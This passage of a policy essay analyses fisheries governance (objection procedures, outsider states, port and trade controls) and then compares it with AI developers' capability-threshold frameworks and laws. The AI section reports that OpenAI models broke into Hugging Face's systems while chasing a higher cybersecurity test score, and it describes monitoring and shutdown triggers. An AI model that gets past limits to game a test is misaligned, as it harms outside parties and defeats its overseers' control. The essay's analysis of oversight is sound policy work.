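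Members tried again in May 2026 and agreed on a yellowfin limit of 436,867 tonnes from 2027, according to IPNLF's *Statement on the conclusion of the 30th Session*. An industry leader quoted in Baird Maritime's *EU secures sustainable tuna management and fairer rules at IOTC 2026* prematurely welcomed the return of "key objecting parties" to the system. On 20 July, IOTC (2026) told members that India had objected to the yellowfin limits and to new limits for swordfish. Ten days later, a second notice from IOTC (2026) reported that Somalia had objected to both measures and two others.

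The skipjack record shows how an opt-out can weaken a harvest control rule. IOTC's review lists no objections to the skipjack procedure that members adopted in 2024, but India, Korea and Somalia objected to the skipjack catch limits adopted the following year. In *Korea's Statement on Resolution 25/03* (2026), the government stressed that it had never before reacted so strongly. If members must adopt a new measure each time they apply a rule, they can object each time, so a state can accept the rule in principle and opt out when it requires a cut. A body could avoid this by having its secretariat announce the new limit under the original measure, with no further vote.

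The most dramatic case concerned drifting fish aggregating devices, floating rafts that attract tuna, many of them young, and make them easier for purse seiners to catch. In February 2023 IOTC members voted 16 to 7, with one abstention, to restrict the devices. SeafoodSource's *Several countries submit objections to IOTC dFAD ban exempting them from rule* reports that the restrictions would have lowered the limit per vessel from 300 to 250 in 2024 and 200 in 2026, and banned use of the devices for 72 days a year.

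Comoros objected within weeks, and IOTC (2023) extended the deadline to 8 August. The EU, whose purse seiners relied on the devices, called parts of the measure unworkable or a disproportionate burden without specific scientific support, according to Agence Europe's *EU expected to object to February IOTC measures*. In its *Statement following the EU's objection to IOTC Resolution 23/02* (2023), Blue Marine Foundation condemned the EU for exempting its entire purse-seine fleet.

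IOTC's *Status of Resolution 2023 02* (2023) lists 11 of the 30 members as having objected by August, the minimum needed to cancel the measure for everyone. Schatz found that no measure of a regional fisheries body had been cancelled this way before. Only seven members had voted against it, so at least four of the objectors had supported it, abstained or not voted. Some objectors had no fleet that the measure would have affected.

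Schatz argues that cancelling a measure should take as many members as adopting it. That rule would be fairer to the majority, but it would have made little difference in 2023, because objections from the few members with large purse-seine fleets would have removed most of the measure's effect anyway. Members adopted a replacement in 2024, and only Oman objected. According to the industry statement in Baird Maritime, Oman promised in May 2026 to withdraw its objection. The 2023 cancellation therefore delayed controls rather than ending them, which is the best argument for letting a large minority force a new negotiation.

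IOTC has done little to discourage objections. According to GTA, TUPA and WWF's *IOTC Objections Report* (2023), the commission saw a need in 2015 for a formal annual review that could lead members to withdraw their objections. In the 2026 review, members are asked only to note the list of objections.

### A veto instead of an opt-out

In a body that decides by consensus, a state that opposes a proposed cut can block it for everyone. Suppose the total allowable catch (TAC) is 100,000 tonnes, scientists advise cutting it to 60,000, and one state with a 30 percent share refuses. The table assumes that fleets catch their full quotas.

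| What happens | Total catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Consensus: the state blocks the cut | 100,000 |
| Opt-out: it objects and keeps its old quota of 30,000 | 72,000 |
| Opt-out: a second state with the same share also keeps its old quota | 84,000 |
| Opt-out: only the first state objects, but it doubles its quota to 60,000 | 102,000 |

An opt-out protects the stock better than a veto as long as few states object and those that do keep roughly to their old limits. It can do worse if objectors set much higher quotas, as the EU did for turbot. The duty to adopt an equivalent measure is therefore very important.

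The table leaves out some advantages of consensus. Members are more likely to follow a measure they have all accepted, and no fleet gains an advantage by exempting itself. But members may have to weaken a measure to reach consensus, and consensus does not always rule out objections. CCAMLR, the Southern Ocean body, lets a member object later to a measure it did not block, for example if its government decides that its delegates went too far.

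The effect of a veto also depends on what happens if members do nothing, as the krill limits showed. If a rule lowers the catch limit automatically unless members agree otherwise, a state that supports the cut can veto attempts to stop it. Consensus therefore works well with automatic triggers but poorly with triggers that require a new decision.

### Whether Article 6 still binds an objector

A state that objects to a regional measure is not bound by it, but its other treaty obligations still apply. Schatz concludes that an objector that has joined the Fish Stocks Agreement must still apply the precautionary approach, including Article 6. India, Korea, Oman and the EU have all joined, so each can object lawfully under IOTC's rules and still breach the Agreement if it then fishes without adequate limits.

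The objector therefore still needs its own limit and planned response. It can argue that it never agreed to the regional response, but it would then have to choose another that could restore the stock. Without such a plan, it would be in breach.

This duty helps much less when states disagree about shares, as they did in the turbot and jack mackerel disputes, because Article 6 does not settle how much each state may take. An objector can accept the total catch that scientists advise, claim a larger part of it and say that the others should catch less. Another party could challenge the objector under the Agreement's compulsory dispute procedure, but it would probably have to prove that the objector's own quota endangered the stock, even though the danger came from all the quotas together.

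The Agreement does not prohibit objection procedures, but it requires members of regional bodies to agree on ways of making timely and effective decisions. Schatz would phase out unrestricted objections. If members will not give them up, they could at least adopt the test that the South Pacific panels applied in 2013 and 2023, under which an objector's own measure must respect both the total catch and the other members' shares.

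## Binding states that stay outside

A state that never joins a regional fisheries body does not need to object to its measures, because a treaty binds only the states that accept it. If the state's fleet can reach the stock, it can catch fish that the members have left in the water. The Fish Stocks Agreement denies such states access to the fish, but that rule binds only states that have joined the agreement, and China, the world's largest fishing nation, has not.

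### Why staying outside pays

The invented stock used earlier supplies at most 100,000 tonnes a year. Suppose three identical states share it, fishing costs them nothing, and each wants the largest long-term catch for itself. States that cooperate choose their fishing rate together, and any state outside the agreement chooses its own in response. *Stability and Success of Regional Fisheries Management Organizations* (Pintassilgo, Finus and colleagues, 2008) sets out a model of this kind, which gives the following results.

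| States that cooperate | Stock (tonnes) | Catch of each member (tonnes) | Catch of each outsider (tonnes) | Total catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 500,000 | 33,333 | – | 100,000 |
| Two | 333,333 | 22,222 | 44,444 | 88,889 |
| None | 250,000 | – | 25,000 | 75,000 |

Without cooperation, each of the three states takes 10 percent of the stock a year. If two of them cooperate, they cut their combined rate from 20 percent to about 13. The third state responds by raising its own rate to 13 percent, and because the stock is also larger, its catch rises from 25,000 tonnes to 44,444.

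A state that leaves full cooperation therefore gains a third. The two that remain get 22,222 tonnes each, less than the 25,000 they would each get if they stopped cooperating too. So the agreement collapses, and all three states end up with a quarter less than they had under full cooperation.

Larger groups have more to gain from cooperating but find it harder to sustain. With ten identical states, full cooperation triples the total catch, from about 33,000 tonnes to 100,000. But each member's share is only 10,000 tonnes, and a state that is the only one to leave can take 44,444. In this model, no agreement among more than two identical states is stable. Pintassilgo and colleagues also ran 50,000 simulations in which fishing costs differed at random. Agreements did better when costs varied widely, but the chance that an agreement covering every state would hold fell to zero once there were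 seven states.

The model leaves out some reasons to cooperate, since its states decide only once whether to join, whereas real governments meet every year and can retaliate. But studies of actual fisheries reach similar conclusions. Pintassilgo, Kronbak and Lindroos (2014), in *International Fisheries Agreements*, survey this work and report that agreements on bluefin tuna and Norwegian herring were unstable even when members could compensate each other. One study of Baltic cod, however, found that an agreement might hold if each state's share reflected what it could gain by leaving. Pintassilgo et al. conclude that states rarely sustain cooperation through self-interest alone, so the legal rules matter a great deal.

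### Access, boarding and ports

Article 8 is meant to deny the outsider its 44,444 tonnes. Only states that join the regional body or agree to apply its measures may fish for the stocks those measures cover. Under Article 17, a party that does neither must still cooperate, and must not authorise its vessels to fish for those stocks. Members must also ask "fishing entities" to cooperate. In practice this term means Taiwan, which has a large distant-water fleet but cannot join the Agreement as a state.

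Article 21 helps enforce the access rule on the high seas, where a vessel is normally subject only to the state whose flag it flies. In the treaty text published by FAO, a member of a regional body may board and inspect vessels of any other party to the Agreement, even one that has not joined that body. If inspectors find clear grounds for suspecting a violation, they notify the flag state, which has three working days to respond and must either investigate or authorise the inspecting state to do so. If the violation is serious and the flag state does nothing, the inspectors may stay on board and, where appropriate, take the vessel to port.

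Serious violations include fishing after a quota has run out and fishing for a stock under a moratorium. Inspectors can therefore help enforce a cut that a reference point has triggered. However, the flag state can take over the case at any time. When it ratified, Austria declared that inspectors must then give up their authority, and that the flag state's prosecutors may decide not to bring charges. Canada had already declared in 1999 that such statements cannot change what the treaty requires.

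Many regional bodies have written their own boarding procedures. ICCAT had not done so by November 2026, when Oceana, The Pew Charitable Trusts and WWF urged it to adopt a scheme like those of CCAMLR, NAFO, SIOFA and WCPFC in their *Call for the ICCAT to support stronger transparency and anti-IUU measures* (2026). The Agreement provides default procedures for bodies without their own, but these cover only vessels whose flag states are parties to the Agreement.

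Port controls have a wider reach because a state does not need the flag state's consent to use them. Article 23 gives a state the right and the duty to use its control over its ports to support conservation measures. It may inspect any fishing vessel that enters voluntarily, and may ban landings when it has established that the catch undermined those measures. Article 33 requires parties to encourage states that have not joined the Agreement to do so, and to take lawful measures to deter those states' vessels from undermining it.

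The table shows how a state's position depends on which treaties it has joined.

| | Joined the Agreement but not the regional body | Joined the regional body but not the Agreement | Joined neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body's catch limits | Must apply them or not fish | Must apply them under the body's own treaty | No treaty duty to apply them |
| A limit and planned response under Article 6 | Required | Required only if the body's treaty has a similar rule | Not required |
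| Boarding without the flag state's consent | Allowed under Article 21 | Allowed if the body has its own scheme | Not allowed |
| Refusal of landings | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

### Who has not joined

The Agreement had 96 parties in July 2026, counting the European Union, according to the Dutch treaty register (Verdragenbank, *Agreement for the implementation of the provisions of the United Nations Convention*). The latest to join were Sierra Leone in February and Albania in June. Twelve states, including China and Argentina, signed in 1995 or 1996 but never ratified. Peru, which has one of the world's largest catches, is not a party, and neither are Mexico and Türkiye.

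Argentina's absence is surprising, because it helped to write the 1993 draft with automatic thresholds. Chile, which also sponsored that draft, joined only in 2016. In its declaration, Chile stressed that the Agreement does not reduce a coastal state's rights in its own zone and that inspectors may use force only in exceptional cases. China raised a similar concern about force when it signed.

Most of these states belong to regional bodies, so the gap is smaller than it appears. China, for example, belongs to WCPFC, ICCAT and CCAMLR; Peru belongs to the South Pacific body; and Mexico and Türkiye belong to ICCAT. As a WCPFC member, China has accepted boarding in the western Pacific without joining the Agreement. But membership does not guarantee cooperation at sea. In 2022 several Chinese squid vessels in the eastern Pacific sailed away from a US Coast Guard cutter that was trying to inspect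 them.

The worst gap is in the southwest Atlantic, where several hundred foreign vessels, many of them Chinese, gather each season to catch squid just outside Argentina's zone. No regional body manages that stock. Article 8 requires parties to set one up where none exists, but neither Argentina nor China is a party. Agreement is harder still because of the territorial dispute over the Falkland Islands, whose waters the squid also pass through. Verdragenbank reproduces Argentina's objection to Britain's extension of the Agreement to the islands. The stock as a whole has no agreed catch limit that a trigger could lower.

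### Whether a state that joined neither is bound

The best argument for binding a state that has joined neither treaty relies on the Law of the Sea Convention. The Convention allows all states to fish on the high seas, but only if they cooperate to conserve the fish. Supporters argue that the Fish Stocks Agreement merely spells out what this duty involves, so a state that ignores a regional body's limits is failing to cooperate. In a 2024 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea also read the Convention's conservation duties as requiring the precautionary approach. The argument can be used directly against China, Argentina and Mexico, which have joined the Convention, but not against Peru or Türkiye, which have not.

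A state can meet its duty to cooperate without accepting whatever the others decide. It could negotiate in good faith, explain why it thinks its share is unfair, and still refuse the result. If the access rule in Article 8 automatically bound every party to the Convention, governments would hardly have needed to ratify the Agreement separately.

Some lawyers argue instead that parts of the Agreement have become customary law, which binds states without a treaty. To become custom, a practice must be widespread, and states must follow it because they believe the law requires it. The case for the precautionary approach is reasonable, since most fisheries treaties written after 1995 include it and China has joined several of them. The case for the access rule is weaker because it restricts a long-standing freedom and several large fishing states have never accepted it in general form.

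Signing the Agreement without ratifying it adds little to a state's obligations. A signatory has a duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join, but China signed nearly thirty years ago, and it is hard to say how much of that duty remains.

A state outside both treaties therefore probably has to cooperate in good faith and take the scientific evidence seriously. It does not have to accept a particular total allowable catch (TAC), or cut its catch because a regional body's trigger requires it. To get an outsider to do either, members have to make fishing without their agreement less profitable.

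### Blacklists and catch documents

Most regional bodies keep a blacklist of vessels that have broken their rules or fished without permission. Members refuse these vessels licences and port services, and many bodies copy each other's lists. But a listing has little effect on the owner if the ship can change its name and flag and find another port.

CCAMLR blacklisted the longliner *Thunder* in 2006 for illegal toothfish fishing, but in December 2014 activists found it still fishing in the Southern Ocean under a Nigerian flag. Although Nigeria was not a member of CCAMLR, it had joined the Fish Stocks Agreement in 2009, and Article 17 therefore forbade it to authorise that fishing. The activists followed the ship for 110 days until it sank off West Africa. Blacklisting had not stopped the other five listed vessels in the fishery either, but within about a year coastal and port authorities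 had detained or sunk them all.

A catch document restricts buyers as well as ships. CCAMLR has required one for every consignment of toothfish since 2000, and members may not import toothfish without it. CCAMLR's estimate of the illegal catch fell from more than 30,000 tonnes in 1996–97 to around 3,000 by the mid-2000s. Most of that fall came before the scheme began, so naval patrols and the depletion of some fishing grounds probably caused much of it. The document made it harder to sell illegal fish openly, but an official can defeat it by signing a false one.

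Coverage is also incomplete. ICCAT has a document for bluefin tuna, but its members are still working on one for bigeye and swordfish. Oceana, The Pew Charitable Trusts and WWF expected members to miss their deadline for a work plan and asked for a measure in 2027.

### Trade bans and closed ports

In 1996 ICCAT told its members to stop importing bluefin tuna from Belize, Honduras and Panama, whose flags many unregulated vessels flew. All three governments later joined ICCAT, and members lifted the bans as the governments brought their fleets under control. The bans changed shipowners' behavior less reliably. Owners had moved some of their ships to other flags, and ICCAT went on to restrict imports from Bolivia, Cambodia and Georgia, among others.

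The European Union has applied this pressure more broadly since 2010. It warns a country that does too little against illegal fishing and can then ban imports of its fish. Under EU law, one factor in these decisions is whether the country has joined the Fish Stocks Agreement. According to the dates in Verdragenbank, sixteen states have joined since the start of 2013, ten of them after an EU warning. The Philippines joined less than four months after its warning, while Sierra Leone took almost ten years. Some of these governments might have joined anyway, but the pattern suggests that access to a large market persuades states more effectively than an appeal to cooperate. The EU had not warned China by 2025, so it has used this method mainly on countries with less power to retaliate.

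A dispute over Norwegian spring-spawning herring shows the strength and limits of a trade ban. In 2013 the Faroe Islands left the sharing agreement and raised their share of the catch from about 5 percent to 17 percent. The EU banned Faroese herring and mackerel and closed its ports to vessels fishing those stocks. A year later the Faroes set a much smaller quota of 40,000 tonnes, and the EU lifted the ban. The pressure reduced the overfishing, but leaving the agreement was still profitable for the Faroes, because the new quota was close to 10 percent of the total allowable catch, almost double their old share.

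Port controls had their clearest success in the northeast Atlantic. From 2007, a foreign vessel could land frozen fish there only after its flag state confirmed that the vessel had a quota and had reported the catch. ICES's estimate of unreported cod from the Barents Sea fell from more than 100,000 tonnes in 2005 to about 15,000 in 2008. Norway and Russia had also tightened other controls, and most of the offenders were members' own vessels. But the check would work equally well on vessels from non-member states that need those ports.

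Ships can avoid a strict port by going to a lax one, so port controls work better when more countries take part. An FAO treaty in force since 2016 requires its parties to refuse port services to vessels involved in illegal fishing. China, which has not ratified the Fish Stocks Agreement, joined this treaty in 2025.

### Cutting off subsidies

Some distant-water fleets would lose money without government support. The World Trade Organization's fisheries agreement, which took effect in September 2025, restricts that support. PBS's *WTO global agreement aimed at reducing overfishing takes effect* reports that 112 countries had accepted it, including China, the United States and the EU's members. Third World Network says the agreement mainly targets subsidies for illegal fishing, fishing overfished stocks and some other activities.

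The WTO Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies gives a regional fisheries body's findings financial consequences for states outside the Fish Stocks Agreement. If a body properly lists a vessel for illegal fishing, WTO members bound by the subsidies treaty must stop subsidising that vessel. If a body recognises a stock as overfished, they may subsidise fishing for it only where measures are in place to rebuild it. A reference point can therefore affect a government that never agreed to Article 6 of the Fish Stocks Agreement. The subsidy rules also give members of a regional body that have subsidised fleets a new reason to resist calling a stock overfished.

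The treaty also bans subsidies for fishing on the high seas where no regional body has authority, which should cover the squid fleet outside Argentina's zone. The treaty has been in force for little more than a year, so there is no good evidence yet that any fleet has shrunk because of it. It will lapse four years after it took effect unless members agree on broader rules or decide to keep it.

### When outsiders ask to join

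If this pressure works, more states will want to join, and members will have to share the catch with them. Under Article 8, states with a "real interest" in a fishery may become members, and the terms of membership must not discriminate against them. Article 10 requires members to agree on how to accommodate newcomers but does not guarantee anyone a quota.

Delegates saw the difficulty in March 1994. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin records a warning that incentives for new entrants might come at the expense of existing members. Delegates also disagreed over whether a newcomer's claim should depend on its "historical" fishing patterns, a test that would have favoured states that had already built up a catch. The adopted Article 11 drops the word "historical". It lists the condition of the stock, each state's fishing practices and contributions to research, and the needs of dependent coastal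 communities and developing states, but does not assign them weights.

In the three-state example, each member gets 33,333 tonnes. If a fourth identical state appears and the members admit it on equal terms, each of the four gets 25,000 tonnes. If they refuse and it fishes anyway, it takes 44,444 tonnes and they get fewer than 15,000 each. Members therefore gain by admitting the newcomer only if they cannot keep it from fishing. The newcomer will accept 25,000 tonnes only if closed ports and markets have made the 44,444 hard to get.

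Regional bodies have responded in different ways. NAFO told prospective members in 1999 that it had already allocated its main stocks and that they should expect little beyond new fisheries and a small common quota. The southern bluefin body gave South Korea 1,140 tonnes when it joined in 2001, after Korean vessels had been catching more than 1,000 tonnes a year from outside. That brought an active fleet under the catch limit, but it also suggested to other governments that the way to get a quota was to start fishing before joining.

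Members can weaken that incentive by giving states no credit for catch taken in defiance of their limits, and by setting aside a small part of each TAC for newcomers that comply. They could also let newcomers lease quota from existing members, which would keep the total unchanged and pay the states that give up fish. Leasing favours richer newcomers, so a reserve would suit developing coastal states better. Members should agree on these terms, as on their own shares, before a trigger cuts the TAC.

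## What AI capability thresholds commit developers and governments to today

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that a developer or government has said will trigger specified safeguards or a halt. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. As of December 2026, none of the leading American developers, the EU, California or New York has a rule that stops training at a capability level set by an outside body.

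In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google pledged to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy any model whose risk they could not keep below those thresholds. The pledge was voluntary and nobody could enforce it, so the companies' own frameworks and a few laws now matter more.

The table compares five current documents on the same six questions. The three company frameworks are voluntary. The EU code of practice is an optional way to comply with the binding AI Act, and California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026.

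| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | EU code | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured? | Help with chemical and biological weapons, AI sabotage, automated research | Biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities | Weapons, cyber, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Weapons, cyber, manipulation, loss of control | Catastrophic risk, by tests the company chooses |
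| Where is the threshold? | Described in words, plus a doubled pace of AI progress | Two levels, High and Critical, described in words | "Critical capability levels", described in words | Tiers the company defines | Thresholds the company defines |
| What margin? | No fixed margin | No fixed margin | Alert thresholds below each level | Required, but the company sets its size | None required |
| What follows? | Safeguards and a public risk report; delay only in two situations | Safeguards before release, and at Critical during development too | A response plan, and a safety case before release | No going ahead unless the risk is acceptable | The company must follow its own framework |
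| Who decides? | Chief executive and a designated officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal group | Internal review bodies | The company, supervised by the EU's AI Office | The company; the state can sue |
| What is the way out? | The board can change the policy | Requirements may loosen if a rival releases without safeguards | The company can revise the framework | A company can leave the code but not the AI Act | Amend the framework and publish reasons |

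### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. To leave a margin, tests were supposed to give warning while a model's "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) was still a factor of six below the threshold.

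Anthropic first dropped the sixfold buffer, which the second version of its policy replaced with informal estimates in October 2024. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish that buffer, and that its methods could not predict a buffer with confidence. The second version also allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

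In May 2025 Anthropic activated the third level of safeguards under its policy, including filters that block help with biological weapons, although the company was not certain that its model had crossed the threshold.

Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause. In the post announcing it, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- *Ambiguous thresholds.* Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available before it finished.
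- *Slow governments.* Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Its own uncertainty made that case weaker, and politicians were more interested in competitiveness and growth.
- *Safeguards beyond one company's reach.* The research institute RAND had judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible", and thought it would probably need help from national security agencies.

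The ambiguity, though real, is a weak reason to drop the pause. A wider margin would have resolved much of it, and so would a rule for acting when in doubt, as Anthropic had done in practice in 2025. The competitive argument is stronger, because if one developer stops and others continue, the pause may reduce total risk very little, and the least careful developers set the pace of development. But Anthropic could have foreseen this problem in 2023, when it made the promise.

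In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, criticises the change, saying it broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) defends Anthropic's general position. The commenter supposes that things go well 80 percent of the time if Anthropic develops advanced AI quickly and 60 percent of the time if a rival does, which would make stopping alone a bad bet. The argument depends on those two figures, which the commenter offers only as an illustration, and a company is poorly placed to judge how much safer it is than its rivals.

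In the new policy, Anthropic is more candid about what it will do under competition, but outsiders can no longer point to a general promise to pause and say the company has broken it.

### What remains of the commitment

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

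Anthropic's most demanding threshold concerns automated research. The company will consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, a doubled pace means 81-fold growth.

Anthropic revised this second test in July to count only the overall pace of progress. If AI doubled that pace while a chip shortage halved it, the pace would be unchanged and the test would not be met. Anthropic reasons that progress would then probably continue at the same rate instead of accelerating. That makes sense for detecting a runaway acceleration, but the models would be just as capable as if chips were plentiful. Anthropic notes that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds may be sensible,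 but it has not set any.

Once a model crosses the automated-research threshold, Anthropic plans to have ambitious security projects under way, keep logs of all critical AI development, test its models' alignment and publish a risk report. It promises to delay development or deployment in only two situations:

1. It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
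2. It has strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level can make such an argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. The promises also don't apply when the company is uncertain about its rivals, whereas Article 6 of the Fish Stocks Agreement requires more caution when information is poor. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and version 3.1 made clear that it remains free to do so, though it would have that freedom without any policy.

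Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer" decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If they justify going ahead largely by citing risks that other developers already create, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. Outside reviewers can publish criticism but cannot stop a model. The policy requires their review only if the trust asks for it, or if the risk report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026.

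### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei explains that Anthropic had recently decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time.

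Anthropic chose to delay, and Amodei cited no capability threshold and said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company adopted the higher standard at the same time as the delay, so outsiders could not have predicted the delay from its policy and cannot tell what would cause another. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar complaint about earlier slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

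In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he thinks companies should slow down. He also announced that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research to make future models more capable.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), they expect the 14-day wait to have a larger effect, pushing back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period of rapid progress. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days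 hopelessly inadequate.

The waiting period is closer than the training delay to a trigger fixed in advance, because Anthropic has named the event that starts it and the activity it will suspend. But Anthropic calls the waiting period an experiment and decides for itself which models advance the frontier.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

A capability threshold triggered a response at OpenAI in 2026. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with High capability. If a model has Critical capability, the framework also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

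On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in an upcoming model, Astra. It tightened security, monitored all of Astra's work as an agent and paused internal activities that did not meet the new controls. It released the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level and describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

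OpenAI acted on doubt instead of waiting for proof, as a precautionary rule should require. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring adds about 20 percent to computing needs. But OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, argues that the framework's safeguard sections set no level of assurance, so it "isn't much of a commitment".

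It is also unclear how strong the internal check is. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). By 18 August, less than two weeks after the Astra finding, the company was rewriting the framework.

The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are better than none, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

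OpenAI had already paused training before the Astra finding, after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the pause.

OpenAI has since added an automatic response that needs no management decision. It trains models without internet access, and the work stops if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This trigger depends on what a model has done, which is much easier to detect than a capability it might have.

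Google DeepMind's framework has the clearest early warning of the three. Its tests include alert thresholds, which a model should reach before the critical level. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, and it began preparing a response. The framework gives no figure for the distance between the alert threshold and the critical level.

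### What governments require

The EU code comes closest to the structure of Annex II. Companies that sign it must define risk tiers, include a safety margin to allow for the limits of their tests, and go ahead with a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. They choose the tiers and the size of the margin themselves. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, and the European Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026.

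California requires large developers to publish a framework with their own thresholds and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that weakens its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days. In response, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit California's law and the EU code. OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic also keeps a compliance framework separate from its scaling policy. Promises that appear only in the companies' voluntary documents are therefore probably harder for a state to enforce.

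New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The original bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law is largely a transparency law like California's.

In the November essay, Amodei outlines a US federal law that would go further. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test frontier models. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, the government could block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, so the company would no longer have the final say. Companies would also have to wait, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that such a wait, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

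Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei also wants the law to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Lifland agrees that governments should be able to block models, but expects disputes over each decision because the science of risk assessment is immature. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Regulators could measure computing power more easily than capability, much as CCAMLR can count krill catches more easily than krill. But a cap would restrict harmless research along with dangerous research.

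## Drafting an AI trigger with the fisheries record in hand

An international AI trigger would need much the same parts as a fisheries rule: something to measure, a limit, a safety margin, an action agreed in advance, and terms for exceptions and for countries that object or don't join. No published work appears to draw this comparison. The closest, CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, draws on nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. *The politics, science and policy of reference points for resource management* (2013) predicts that reference points will be useful well beyond fisheries, but it is referring to other ecosystems. The steps below are therefore an original argument by analogy, and nobody has tested them.

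### What to measure

CCAMLR can close the krill fishery near its catch limit because it counts catches, while the assessors of northern cod mistook a rising catch rate for a growing stock. For AI, computing power is easy to count. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the computing used in pretraining, an early test for deciding which models to regulate, as an example of a proxy that can become misleading, because developers now add much of a model's ability after pretraining, which that measure doesn't capture.

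Capability tests track the danger more closely, but they become less useful as models improve. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) judges possible indicators by whether scores still have room to rise, whether evaluators across the field accept the test, and whether it bears on the actual risk. One widely used set of written questions on biological threats fails the first criterion because leading models already score near the top.

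A test can also measure the wrong part of the danger. Suppose an attack has three stages that must all succeed, with chances of 50, 10 and 10 percent, so that the whole attack succeeds 0.5 percent of the time. A model that makes the first stage certain only doubles that figure, while one that raises the second stage to 50 percent multiplies it by five. Anterola and colleagues find that most biological tests concentrate on the early stages, where information is the main obstacle, and that the later stages have no agreed test.

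A drafter could pair a test of the hardest stages with a measure of computing power and let either one trigger the response. Southern bluefin tuna managers also use several kinds of data, but their formula adds and multiplies them, so a misleading index can outweigh a sound one. Letting either indicator trigger the response by itself would cause more false alarms but reduce the chance of missing a real danger.

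### Where to put the limit

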